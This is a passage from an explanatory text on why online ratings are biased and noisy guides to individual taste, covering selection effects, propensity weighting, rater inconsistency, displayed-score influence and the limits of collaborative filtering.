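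To see what happens when everyone has to answer, Hu and colleagues gave a CD, *Mr. A-Z*, to 66 students, and 60 of them rated it. The students' average rating was 3.12, against 3.54 on Amazon. Over 90% of the students gave two, three or four stars, compared with under 40% of Amazon's reviewers. Only 3% of the students gave five stars, while nearly half of the Amazon reviewers did.

The most informative difference is in one-star ratings, which made up 7% of the students' ratings and 17% of those on Amazon. People who choose to buy a CD should dislike it less often than people who are handed one, so that difference alone would have made one-star ratings rarer on Amazon. Hu and colleagues explain the excess by people's readiness to "brag or moan", meaning that only buyers with strong feelings bother to write reviews. The students who felt most passionately about their ratings also said they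 were most willing to post them on Amazon (the correlation was 0.62). However, the comparison covers one CD and a small group of students, none of whom had paid for it, and having paid might make a disappointed buyer harsher as well as more likely to write a review.

The pattern extends well beyond Amazon, though its strength varies. Schoenmueller (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that scores cluster at the extremes on most platforms. The clustering depends on how selective people are about what they review, and it makes reviews less informative.

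Whether the purchase filter does harm depends on who uses the ratings. Someone reading reviews of a country album probably likes country music already, so they need the opinions of other country fans. A recommender may show the album to people who would never have looked for it, and the fans' enthusiasm is a poor guide for them.

The mix of buyers can also change over time. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites several studies in which early buyers rated a product differently from later ones. Suppose an album's first 100 raters are devoted fans who give it 4.5 stars on average, and the next 300 are casual listeners who give it 3.5. The average falls from 4.5 to 3.75 although nobody has changed their mind. A recommender that learns from the first 100 ratings will overestimate how much casual listeners will like the album.

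### Giving rare ratings more weight

A made-up song shows how selection shifts an average and how a platform might shift it back. Of 100 listeners, 20 would give the song five stars, 30 would give it three and 50 would give it one, so the true average is 2.4. They differ in how readily they post:

| Score | Listeners who would give it | Chance of posting | Ratings posted | Listeners each rating stands for |
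|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose 100 listeners would give a song 2.4 stars on average, but only 23 of them rate it, and their ratings average 3.0. All 100 would give a second song three stars, and ten of them rate it, so its ratings also average 3.0. The two songs appear equally good, even though listeners prefer the second by 0.6 stars on average. If they liked the second song slightly less, it could rank below the first despite still being preferred. Who chooses to rate can therefore change the order of recommendations as well as the general level of scores.

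If the platform knows the chances of posting, it can divide each rating by its chance. Each posted three then stands for the ten listeners it represents, and the average comes out right:

(10 × 5 ÷ 0.5 + 3 × 3 ÷ 0.1 + 10 × 1 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 100 = (100 + 90 + 50) ÷ 100 = 2.4

This is inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" means the chance that a rating appears. It works because a rating that appears with probability p, and counts 1/p times when it does, counts once on average. Statisticians have long used it in surveys and medical studies. Schnabel and colleagues applied it to matrix factorisation by dividing each squared error by the rating's propensity:

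Σ (rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)² / pᵤᵢ + the usual penalty on large parameters, summed over the known ratings

A perfect correction recovers the scores people would post if they rated everything. If they would shade those scores, the shading is still there.

### Where the correction breaks down

A platform that decides at random which items people rate knows the propensities, because it set them. When people decide for themselves, the platform has to estimate them. Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways to do so, one of which uses Bayes' rule:

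P(posted | score) = P(score | posted) × P(posted) ÷ P(score)

For the five-star ratings in the example, this gives (10/23 × 23/100) ÷ 20/100 = 0.5, as it should. The platform can calculate the first two quantities from its own records, but voluntary ratings don't show the last one, the share of all listeners who would give the song five stars. To estimate it, the platform needs at least a small sample of ratings for random items.

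One way to correct for the missing opinions is to predict who rates what from known facts, such as a person's age or whether the site promoted the item. This needs no random sample, but it assumes that people's opinions have no further effect on whether they rate once those facts are accounted for.

Correcting with the wrong propensities can increase the error. Suppose people who would give five stars post half the time, but the platform assumes they post a quarter of the time. It then counts each posted five as four listeners instead of two. The estimate becomes (200 + 90 + 50) ÷ 100 = 3.4, further from the truth than the uncorrected 3.0. Schnabel and colleagues also use a version that divides by the total weight, here 120, instead of by the number of listeners. It gives 2.8, which is closer but still wrong.

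Very small propensities make the estimate unstable even when the platform knows them exactly. Suppose the 50 listeners who would give one star post only 0.2% of the time, and everyone else posts as before. About nine times in ten, none of the 50 posts anything and the estimate is 1.9. Most other times exactly one of them posts, that rating counts as 500 listeners, and the estimate is 6.9 on a five-star scale. The estimates average 2.4 over many repetitions, but the platform gets only one. Schnabel and colleagues note that it may help to deliberately overestimate the smallest propensities, which adds some bias but makes the estimate more stable. If a propensity is zero, there is never a rating to weight.

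In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, correcting for the chance that a rating is posted never did worse than no correction, even when those chances were poorly estimated. This is encouraging, but the simulations made the chance of posting depend only on the score, as the correction assumed.

### Tests on randomly collected ratings

Real people's ratings of random items are a harder test. On the Yahoo songs, weighting reduced Schnabel and colleagues' average error from 1.154 stars to 0.810. They also built a mock online shop with 300 coats and asked 290 paid online workers to find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error much less on the coats, from 0.920 to 0.860. This may be partly because the Yahoo correction used a small share of the random ratings to estimate propensities, while the coat correction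 used none.

More recent results for the basic method are modest. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Chen and Zhang, 2025) compares over 20 existing methods with its own, none of which was trained on random ratings. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one, so guessing gets 0.5. The third data set, from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, records how much of each video people watched.

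| Data | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | 0.682 | 0.690 | about 0.71 |
| Coats | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.775 |
| Kuaishou videos | 0.835 | 0.836 | about 0.85 |

Besides the lack of random ratings, the choice of measure may explain why weighting helped so much in 2016 and so little here. People gave random songs low scores, so a correction that lowered every prediction equally would greatly reduce the error in stars. But it would not change the order of the songs, so the AUC and the top recommendation would stay the same. In *Recommender Systems*, Marlin and colleagues did find that modelling the missing ratings improved the ranking of random songs. They warn that most of those songs had low scores, so the test may mainly measure how well a model tells one disliked song from another.

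Zhang and colleagues blame hidden influences that affect both whether someone rates an item and how much they like it. A friend's recommendation, for example, could do both without the platform recording it. When they simulated these influences with a correlation of 0.6, the standard methods, corrected and uncorrected, had mean squared errors between 3.3 and 3.6, compared with 1.5 for their new method. The new method estimates the correlation from the data, assuming the hidden influences follow a normal distribution. With little or no correlation, ordinary weighting did better than the new method.

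Weighting has done better in some other tests. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) reports that weighting beat uncorrected models on videos that Kuaishou had shown to people at random. These data also record behaviour rather than ratings.

Many newer methods need random ratings for training as well as testing. *ConAlign* (2026) trains its method on half of the random ratings in the Yahoo and Coat data. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use random ratings to correct badly estimated propensities, but notes that such ratings are costly and scarce. According to *Invariant debiasing learning for recommendation via biased imputation* (2024), methods trained without random ratings perform poorly and inconsistently.

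The scarcity also limits what we can learn from the tests. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) still uses the songs from 2006 and the 290 coat shoppers, alongside Kuaishou data. Researchers have tried so many times to improve scores on the same few data sets that it's hard to know how well the winning methods would work elsewhere. A platform could find out by asking its own users about randomly chosen items.

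### Silence on eBay

Unlike LaunchCast, a shopping site has a record of who bought something but didn't rate it. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that eBay buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, so a buyer who leaves no rating is somewhat more likely to be unhappy. They therefore judged sellers by their positive ratings as a share of all transactions, rather than of all ratings.

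Measuring positive ratings as a share of all ratings can rank sellers differently from measuring them as a share of sales. Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales. The first has 79 positive ratings, one negative rating and 20 buyers who left no rating. The second has 50 positive ratings, no negative ones and 50 buyers who left no rating. The second seller ranks higher by share of ratings, with 100% against 98.75%, but the first ranks higher by share of sales, with 79% against 50%.

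But buyers also stay silent for reasons unrelated to bad service. Hui and colleagues argue that people are more likely to rate a seller when the purchase has taught them something about that seller, which happens less often once the seller has a long record. Among sellers who joined eBay in March 2011 and made at least 86 sales in their first year, they found that later sales were less likely to get a rating. This complicates Nosko and Tadelis's measure, a seller's positive ratings as a share of sales, because it would fall over time even if the service stayed the same. Comparing sellers at the same stage would be fairer.

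Hui and colleagues conclude that biased ratings can still be informative. They fitted a model to the eBay data, with some parameters taken from a survey of online shoppers, and calculated that 25 sales, which produce roughly 17 ratings, are enough to tell a good seller from a bad one more than 95% of the time. Buyers would learn faster if they all had to leave a rating, and encouraging them to share bad experiences would help almost as much.

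Their model makes the task fairly easy because sellers are either good or bad, buyers who rate always do so truthfully, and every rating is evidence about the same fact. A recommender has to estimate how much one person would like each of thousands of items, and other people's ratings are evidence about that only if their tastes are similar to that person's.

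## How much does a rating depend on the moment and the screen?

Even if everyone rated everything honestly, the same opinion could produce different ratings. People who rate a film twice often give it different scores. Some listeners press "like" for nearly every song, while others rarely do. Seeing a score on the screen also pulls people's ratings towards it. Random changes mostly cancel out over many ratings, and a recommender can adjust for a rater who is always generous. The effect of a displayed score is harder to remove because it moves ratings towards what the platform already predicted.

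### Rating the same film twice

In 2009, Xavier Amatriain and colleagues measured how consistently people rate films by having them rate the same ones more than once. The root-mean-square difference between sets of ratings ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156 stars, depending on which sets they compared.

Each of these figures compares two imperfect ratings, so it overstates the error in either one. Suppose a rating is

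r = m + ε

where m is the average score this person would give this film over many occasions, and ε is a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors on two occasions are independent and equally large, the difference between the ratings has a variance of 2σ². Dividing the measured differences by √2 therefore gives a σ of about 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

Errors of that size can easily reverse the order of two films. If a person's scores would average 4.0 for one film and 3.5 for another, with a σ of 0.5 for both, a single pair of ratings would put the film with the lower average first about 24% of the time, ignoring the rounding to whole stars. Hundreds of ratings would average much of this error out, but many people rate only a few items.

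Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Assessment of Prediction Techniques*, had 67 online workers rate five film and television trailers five times each, with other trailers mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Only 27% of the participants rated consistently, and 49% gave the same trailer three or more different scores. The share who changed their score ranged from half for the steadiest trailer to nine in ten for the least steady. In a similar experiment that they describe in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), people were more consistent, with 35% never changing their score and only 15% using three or more.

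These sessions were short, so a change in long-term taste can't explain the differences. But repetition changes how people rate. In another experiment, Jasberg and Sizov had 110 people rate photographs of European landmarks, five of which appeared repeatedly. Average scores shifted after the first round, stayed stable from the second to the fourth, and became more erratic in the fifth, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. They calculate that measuring a recommender's accuracy precisely would take at least 1,000 ratings of the same item by the same person, more than anyone would agree to give.

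### The magic barrier

Because people are inconsistent, even a perfect forecaster would make errors on a test like the Netflix Prize. Researchers call the lowest error that any algorithm could expect to achieve the magic barrier. If Δ is the gap between a prediction and the person's average score m, the approximation in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* gives

expected test error ≈ √(average of σ² + average of Δ²)

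A forecaster who knew every m would have a Δ of zero and still be left with the σ term, which is the barrier.

If Netflix members were as inconsistent as the raters in the least consistent comparison in Amatriain's study, the barrier in the Netflix Prize would be about 0.58 stars. Taking that out of the winner's error leaves √(0.8554² − 0.58²), or about 0.63 stars, that a better algorithm could still fix. The same calculation for Netflix's own Cinematch leaves 0.75. On these borrowed figures, the winning team cut the fixable error by about 17%, compared with 10% for the total error.

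Real improvements become harder to detect as a model gets closer to the barrier. With a σ of 0.58, a model whose predictions are off by 0.2 stars has a test error of 0.61. Halving its mistakes to 0.1 stars lowers the test error only to 0.59.

A platform can estimate its own barrier by asking people to rate things again. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* did this on Moviepilot, a commercial film site, where 306 people gave 6,299 new opinions in spring 2011. Unlike the original ratings, these opinions didn't appear on people's profiles or affect their recommendations, so some of the difference between the old and new ratings may come from people caring less about the survey. Some may also come from changes in taste since the first rating.

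The barrier is also slightly uncertain. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) points out that even a perfect forecaster's error would change if everyone rated again, so two excellent systems could swap ranks on a second test. Jasberg and Sizov argue that if Netflix's Cinematch was already close to the best possible, the chance of wrongly judging the Netflix Prize winner to be better was as high as 30%.

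This is too pessimistic, because it applies results from 67 people and five trailers to a far larger contest. Random errors matter less as a test grows, and the Netflix test data held about 2.8 million ratings. With that many ratings and a σ of 0.58, the formula for the spread in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* implies that the winner's score would typically move by about 0.0003 stars if everyone rated again. The winner beat Cinematch by 0.096 stars, so inconsistent ratings can't plausibly account for the whole improvement, though they could have affected near-ties at the top of the leaderboard. The problem is serious on small tests. In the same paper's simulations, it took at least 2,500 ratings to reliably distinguish two good systems whose errors differed by 10%.

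Asking people to rate the same items again can't reveal a consistent bias, such as always giving five stars to documentaries they consider worthy but find boring. Even a system that reached the barrier could therefore fail to predict private utility.

### Generous and picky listeners

People also differ in how they use a scale. Piki, a music-discovery app, plays 30-second clips and makes listeners rate each one "dislike", "like" or "super-like" before they can hear the next. Listeners can't search for songs or skip rating the ones they feel lukewarm about, which removes most of the selection that distorted Yahoo's ratings. But some listeners receive small payments for rating, which gives them a reason to click through quickly.

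Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, counted a dislike as 0, a like as 1 and a super-like as 2. They then predicted each rating from the listener's average rating of other songs and other listeners' average rating of the same song. The listener's own average was the more useful predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in that average was associated with a rating 0.279 points higher, compared with 0.114 points for the same increase in the song's average.

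Averaging a song's ratings did not fully cancel out differences in how generously people rate. Shahout and colleagues split each song's ratings randomly into two halves and predicted its average in one half. The usual generosity of the people in that half predicted it better (0.478) than the song's average in the other half did (0.300). The two predicted about equally well for songs with around 14 more ratings than usual.

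In a made-up example, two groups of three listeners each hear a different new song. Song A's listeners like everything, so all three like it and its average is 1.0. Song B's listeners usually like one song in five, but two of the three like it, so its average is 0.67. Song A ranks higher, although the likes for B are much better evidence about the song. If the platform subtracts each listener's usual average from their rating, A scores 0 and B scores 0.47.

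The user bias bᵤ in matrix factorisation makes roughly this correction, so differences in generosity distort public averages and charts more than personal predictions. But no correction can recover an order of preference from someone who presses "like" on every song. A high average can also mean either that someone presses "like" easily or that they really do enjoy most of what they hear. This ambiguity matters when comparing how satisfied two people are, but not when ranking songs for one person.

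### What a few seconds' delay did

In February 2021 Piki began making listeners wait before they could rate. The dislike button unlocked after 3 seconds, like after 6 and super-like after 12. The share of dislikes rose, and the share of listeners who liked every song fell from about 10% to about 3%. The data covers 396 listeners before the change and 1,071 after, so newcomers with different habits may account for some of the difference.

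Piki later ran a randomised trial that varied only the delay on the like button, keeping dislike at 3 seconds and super-like at 12. The last two columns of the table show how much a rating rose when the listener's or the song's average was one standard deviation higher.

| Delay before "like" | Listeners | Listener's average | Song's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 429 | 0.259 | 0.132 |
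| 6 seconds | 331 | 0.277 | 0.149 |
| 9 seconds | 408 | 0.273 | 0.168 |

With longer delays, a song's average rating predicted the next listener's rating somewhat better. Differences in how generously listeners rated mattered as much as before, so the delays didn't make listeners use the scale more similarly.

Longer delays also produced fewer likes and more super-likes. Shahout and colleagues suggest that people who have waited nine seconds for the like button don't mind waiting three more for the super-like. If so, some songs got a super-like instead of a like because the like button appeared later, not because anyone enjoyed them more.

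When listeners have to wait a few seconds before they can press "like", a like means they thought the song was worth the wait. The delay discourages thoughtless likes, but it gives anyone in a hurry a reason to press "dislike", which always unlocks first or at the same time. The closer agreement between listeners is a good sign, but Shahout and colleagues had no separate measure of enjoyment to compare the ratings with.

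### Stars aren't evenly spaced

Star ratings rank items, but they don't show that the step from three stars to four is as large as the step from four to five. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) recall that Amatriain criticised recommender researchers in 2011 for treating these ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers, and complain that the field largely still does.

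Uneven steps would be harmless if the system knew exactly what score a person would give, because a higher score would still mean a better item. But a model trained on squared error predicts an average of possible scores, and averages depend on the spacing. Suppose a member would enjoy films at these levels, on an invented scale from 0 to 100:

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
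| Enjoyment | 10 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 95 |

The member is certain to give one film four stars and equally likely to give another five stars or two. The platform shows the safe film first because its predicted rating is 4.0, compared with 3.5 for the riskier one. But the member's enjoyment is 60 for a four-star film, 95 for a five-star film and 40 for a two-star film, so the riskier film has the higher average enjoyment, (95 + 40) ÷ 2 = 67.5. Such a system will show too many safe films to someone who saves five stars for films they love, even if every rating is honest and in the right order.

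It is hard to find the right spacing between stars, because enjoyment has no natural unit and people may space their stars differently. The choice of scale may matter less, since Dan Cosley and colleagues found in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) that people rate fairly consistently across different scales.

### The pull of a predicted score

In one experiment, the same researchers had people re-rate films with a predicted score on the screen. People tended to rate towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate. They could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, concluded in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* that such a system can gain some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term.

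In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review later experiments, most of them their own, that measured how much a displayed recommendation changes the rating someone gives after trying the item. They call this effect preference pollution. In a typical experiment, participants see a predicted rating that the researchers have randomly raised or lowered, watch or listen to the item, and then rate it. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raises people's ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect appears for films, television shows, songs and jokes.

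When ratings move towards the predictions a platform displays, its recommender looks more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would give a film three stars without seeing a prediction, but the platform displays a prediction of five. If the rating moves 35% of the way towards the prediction, the person posts 3 + 0.35 × 2 = 3.7. The platform records an error of 1.3 stars when its real error was 2. Netflix displayed its predictions as stars for years, so some of its members' ratings may have shifted in this way. If a platform trains on shifted ratings, the error feeds into later predictions.

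Seeing the average of other people's ratings affects a person's own rating about as much as seeing a personal prediction. Showing both together had about the same effect as showing either alone, though people seemed to give more weight to the personal prediction.

Adomavicius and colleagues also tried seven ways of displaying predictions, and none removed the bias. When people answered with a numerical star rating, graphical displays caused less bias than numbers did. This fits a broader finding that the bias is stronger when the prediction and the answer use the same format. Netflix's switch to a "% Match" score and thumbs gave the two different formats, which may have weakened the bias, but the researchers only suggest testing this.

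When the researchers told people that a list contained their top recommendations but showed no predicted ratings, they found no discernible effect on later ratings. Adding the predicted ratings brought the usual effect back. It seems the predicted ratings cause the effect, and people can take a recommendation without copying it into their rating. However, this comparison is less direct than those in the other experiments. Nobody would believe a list of their worst matches, so the researchers compared lists labelled as top recommendations with lists without that label.

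### Votes from earlier readers

Each new rating becomes part of what the next person sees, so one rating can influence those that follow. Ordinary data can't show how strong this effect is, since a comment with many positive votes may simply be good. In *Social influence bias* (August 2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor avoided this problem by randomly manipulating scores on a social news site where readers vote on each other's comments. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News.

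A raised score made readers 32% more likely to give a positive rating. For example, if 5% of readers would otherwise have voted for a comment, 6.6% now would. The effect accumulated, raising final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract quoted in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. A lowered score didn't cause a similar cumulative drop, because readers corrected it with positive votes.

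Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, describes the result as path dependence. Two equally good comments can end up with different scores because of a little early luck.

Some of the 25% comes from higher turnout rather than from readers changing their minds, because the manipulation led more people to vote and readers of this site tend to vote positively. The effect also varied with the topic and with whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Votes on comments are public and partly social, so some readers may have wanted to support a friend or join the majority, as in the audience effects on freelance ratings. The 32% is therefore a poor guide to how far an average star rating would sway someone who has just watched a film alone.

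Unlike comment scores, predicted ratings pull people's own ratings down as well as up. Readers may push back against an undeservedly low comment score because they see it as unfair to the commenter. A low prediction for a film wrongs nobody, so people have less reason to resist it.

### Does the score change the enjoyment too?

Displaying a high predicted score could change the rating people give a film without changing how much they enjoy it. Someone who isn't sure whether the film deserves three stars or four may use the score to decide. But the score could also put people in a good mood for the film, or draw their attention to its strengths, so that they enjoy it more. Their higher rating would then be an honest report of their experience.

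The re-rating experiment shows that enjoyment can't be the whole explanation. Participants had already seen the films when the prediction appeared, so it could change how they remembered a film or which star they chose, but not how much they had enjoyed it.

The prediction's pull also appears when people rate a show or a joke straight after experiencing it, so uncertain memory isn't the whole explanation either. Adomavicius and colleagues think several mechanisms may be at work. People may treat a prediction they trust as evidence of the correct rating, or the prediction may shape their attitude before they start watching.

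In the payment experiments, participants saw predicted ratings for songs, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered, and said how much they would pay for each song, from 0 to 99 cents. A prediction one star higher raised that price by almost 20%, for example from 40 cents to nearly 48. The effect persisted even when participants had to listen to a sample of each song first.

Something about the participants' valuation of the song had changed. Real money was at stake, so careless answers alone don't explain the effect. They also can't have copied the number directly, because the prediction was in stars and the answer was in cents.

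But paying more doesn't show that they enjoyed the sample more. Few people know exactly what a song is worth to them, so the price they name is as easy to influence as a star rating. Buyers who trust the recommender might also pay more for a song with a high predicted rating because they reasonably expect to like it more over time.

The result's implications for private utility depend on what v means. If v means what people would choose, the displayed score changed v itself, at least for a while. A rating collected under that score might match the person's choices quite well, but both would have been different if the screen had shown another score. If v means enjoyment, the payments don't show whether the score changed it. An experiment could help answer this by showing the score to some people before they listen and to others only afterwards, just before they rate. Any extra effect in the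 first group would have to come from the listening itself, or from what people remember of it. Asking both groups to rate again weeks later, with no score on the screen, would show whether the difference lasts.

Adomavicius and colleagues don't know whether people can use a predicted rating to choose an item and then ignore the prediction when they rate it. Until someone finds out, a platform that wants ratings less influenced by its predictions can recommend items without showing scores. People would have less help deciding what to try, and if high scores do add to enjoyment, they would enjoy the items a little less.

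## How well do other people's ratings predict one person's taste?

People like different things, so other people's ratings would be a limited guide to one person's taste even if everyone rated everything sincerely. In a survey about films, two people's ratings of the same films were only weakly related, and a huge crowd's average ratings predicted one viewer's ratings only moderately well. Collaborative filtering does better by giving more weight to people with similar taste, but it works badly for people whose taste is unlike almost everyone else's. For some of them, it ranks items less accurately than a random order would.

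### An average that describes nobody

If 50 of 100 viewers give a horror film five stars and the other 50 give it one, its average is three, although nobody thinks it deserves three. Three is still the single guess with the lowest squared error, but it is two stars off for every viewer. If 80 of the same people give a thriller three stars and the other 20 give it four, its average is 3.2.

A platform that ranks films by their average rating shows all 100 viewers the thriller, which they rate 3.2 stars on average. If the platform knew which 50 viewers like horror, it could show them the horror film, which they would rate 5 stars, and show everyone else the thriller. If horror fans and the others like the thriller equally, the average would rise by 0.9 stars to (5 + 3.2) ÷ 2 = 4.1. That gain would come entirely from knowing whose ratings to use for whom.

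### Two viewers of the same film

Pascal Wallisch, a psychologist at New York University, and Jake Whritner asked 3,204 people how much they had liked the films they had seen from a list of 209, according to Washington Square News' *Don't Judge a Film by its Rating* (2017). Wallisch reports in The Creativity Post's *Predicting Movie Taste* that the correlation between two viewers' ratings averaged 0.26, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Two people typically differed by 1.25 stars on a scale from zero to four. Some of that gap comes from inconsistency rather than taste, since people also disagree with their own earlier ratings.

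Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out. If every pair of people has the same correlation ρ, the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of n other people's is

ρ√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between two viewers' ratings is ρ = 0.26, the correlation between one viewer's ratings and the average of other viewers' ratings is 0.45 with ten others and 0.50 with a hundred. It can't exceed √ρ, which is 0.51 here, however many viewers are averaged. This fits the survey well, where average scores from IMDb, a film site where anyone can rate, had a correlation of 0.49 with a single viewer's ratings. The square of the limit is ρ, so even the average of an unlimited crowd would account for only about 26% of the variation in one viewer's ratings.

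Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this limit. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports that when researchers randomly split the people who had rated the beauty of a set of images into two halves, the halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.976. A new group of raters would therefore produce almost the same averages. Yet the correlation between two individuals was only about 0.40, for which the formula gives a limit of about 0.63 for predicting one person.

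How well other people's ratings predict one person's taste depends on what they are rating. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites figures for how closely individuals agree with the average of everyone else: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.39 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. A list of the top-rated faces would suit most people fairly well, and far more people than a list of the top-rated paintings would.

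### Critics and crowds

Professional critics were no better than the public at predicting one person's taste in films, although they have more experience and agree with each other more. In *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017), a New York University paper, Wallisch and Whritner found that even Roger Ebert, one of America's best-known critics, predicted how much someone would like a film no better than a randomly chosen participant did. A few ordinary viewers, whom they call "superpredictors", did as well as the best public averages.

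*A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reported a different result for wine. It combined ratings of 1,978 Bordeaux wines by 14 critics or wine publications with ratings by 120 amateurs on Vivino, a wine-rating site.

| Average correlation between | Films | Bordeaux wines |
|---|---|---|
| Two amateurs | 0.26 | 0.27 |
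| Two critics | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| A critic and an amateur | no better than two amateurs | 0.36 |

Amateurs agreed with each other about as little on wines as on films, but wine critics' ratings predicted amateurs' taste better than other amateurs' ratings did. A recommender predicting which of two wines an amateur would prefer was right over 3% more often when it used critics' ratings instead of amateurs'. It was also more accurate using only the most similar critic than using several similar amateurs.

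The critics' advantage may come partly from how few amateurs had rated each wine. On average, each critic had rated 53.3% of the wines and each amateur 4.7%, or about seven critics and six amateurs per wine. Extending the formula above to critics gives a limit of 0.36 ÷ √0.60, or about 0.46, for predicting an amateur from an unlimited panel of critics, compared with √0.27, or about 0.52, from an unlimited crowd of amateurs. This suggests that a large enough crowd of amateurs would predict better than the critics. The calculation is rough because it assumes that all pairs agree equally, but it fits an earlier finding by Xavier Amatriain and colleagues that a film recommender did slightly better with thousands of amateurs than with selected critics.

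How well a film's average score predicts one person's ratings depends on whose ratings are averaged. Scores from Rotten Tomatoes, which sums up critics' reviews, had a correlation of 0.55 with a single critic's ratings but only 0.33 with a single viewer's. For IMDb scores, the correlation with a single viewer's ratings was 0.49. Critics seem to agree partly about things that matter less to other viewers. Neil Hunt complained that Netflix members rated like critics. If they did, their ratings could have been a worse guide to what others would enjoy.

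### Finding people with similar taste

If the whole crowd's average is a poor guide, a platform can use only the ratings of people with similar taste. But it has to identify those people from the items they have rated in common with the user, and a few shared ratings can mislead. Suppose 250 people whose tastes are completely unrelated to the user's have each rated the same five jokes as the user. If ratings are normally distributed, about 13 of those people would show a correlation above 0.8 with the user by chance. They would look like close matches, but their ratings wouldn't help predict what the user thinks of the next joke.

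Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, tested this trade-off using ratings from 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. They divided the people into communities of 250 and predicted which of two jokes each person would find funnier. Copying the preference of a randomly chosen member was right about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

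When participants had rated only five jokes, methods that mainly averaged many people's opinions worked best for more than 80% of them. Methods that relied more heavily on similar people did better than averaging everyone's opinions only after about 15 jokes. By 75 jokes, simple averaging was best for only 10% of participants. Copying the single most similar person almost never worked best, because even a good match has quirks.

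After 25 jokes, the crowd's average was right more than 70% of the time for people with mainstream tastes, but less than half the time for people with unusual ones. People with unusual tastes could therefore benefit most from finding others like them, and a platform that shows them whatever is popular until it has more data on them would serve them worst.

### Who gets worse-than-random predictions

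Commercial recommenders use more elaborate methods, but these have the same difficulty with unusual tastes. Analytis and Hager (2023), in *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, compared five algorithms, including a form of matrix factorisation that became popular during the Netflix Prize. They used the jokes, a set of portrait photographs that 2,513 people had rated, and film ratings from MovieLens, a noncommercial recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. They measured how often an algorithm put two items in the same order as the user did, so random guessing gets 50%. The ranges cover the five algorithms:

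| Ratings of | All users, on average | Best-served 1% | Worst-served 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60–65% | 81–83% | 42–43% |
| Faces | 69–71% | about 80% | 41–46% |
| Jokes | 61–66% | 79–80% | 43–45% |

For jokes, the best algorithm was about 66% accurate, compared with about 54% for one random person's opinion. That is roughly a quarter of the improvement needed for perfect prediction, which is impossible because people are inconsistent.

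The worst-served users would be better off with a random order. Analytis and Hager call the group below 50% "substantial" in their introduction and "small" in their results, and they don't give its size. Some of its members may have been unlucky, since the lowest scores among thousands of people reflect chance as well as bad predictions, especially for MovieLens users with few ratings to test on.

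Accuracy depended strongly on how a person's taste related to everyone else's, so luck can't explain the whole pattern. The researchers measured this relationship by the average correlation between a user's ratings and other users', and by how much those correlations varied. Together, the two measures accounted for 64–86% of the differences in accuracy between users for jokes and faces, and 12–54% for films. Missing ratings can't have caused the differences for jokes and faces, because everyone in those datasets had rated every item.

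The variation between correlations matters because it shows whether a person with unusual taste shares it with anyone. Someone who dislikes most popular films but loves silent comedy, as a few hundred others do, will have a low average correlation with other raters but a few high ones. An algorithm can use those few hundred people's ratings to make decent predictions. It does worst for someone who disagrees mildly with almost everyone, because no group shares their taste and most people's preferences are misleading. If someone's ratings are unrelated to anyone else's, predictions should be about as good as chance.

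A platform's average accuracy can improve even as its predictions get worse for users with unusual tastes, because small gains across its many mainstream users can outweigh those losses. Measuring accuracy for each user would reveal this. It wouldn't improve the predictions, but the platform could at least stop treating confident-looking ones as equally reliable for everyone.

### What people expect of films they haven't seen

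Even a rough prediction is useful if it tells people something they don't already know about whether they will like a film. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) therefore asked MovieLens users how good they expected unseen films to be and how sure they were.

For each of over 1,000 users in the six-month experiment, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that MovieLens rated most promising into three groups. MovieLens could recommend films from the first group, and users also answered questions about films in that group. MovieLens asked about some films from the second group without recommending them, which brought those films to the user's attention. The third group was a control, with no recommendations or questions.

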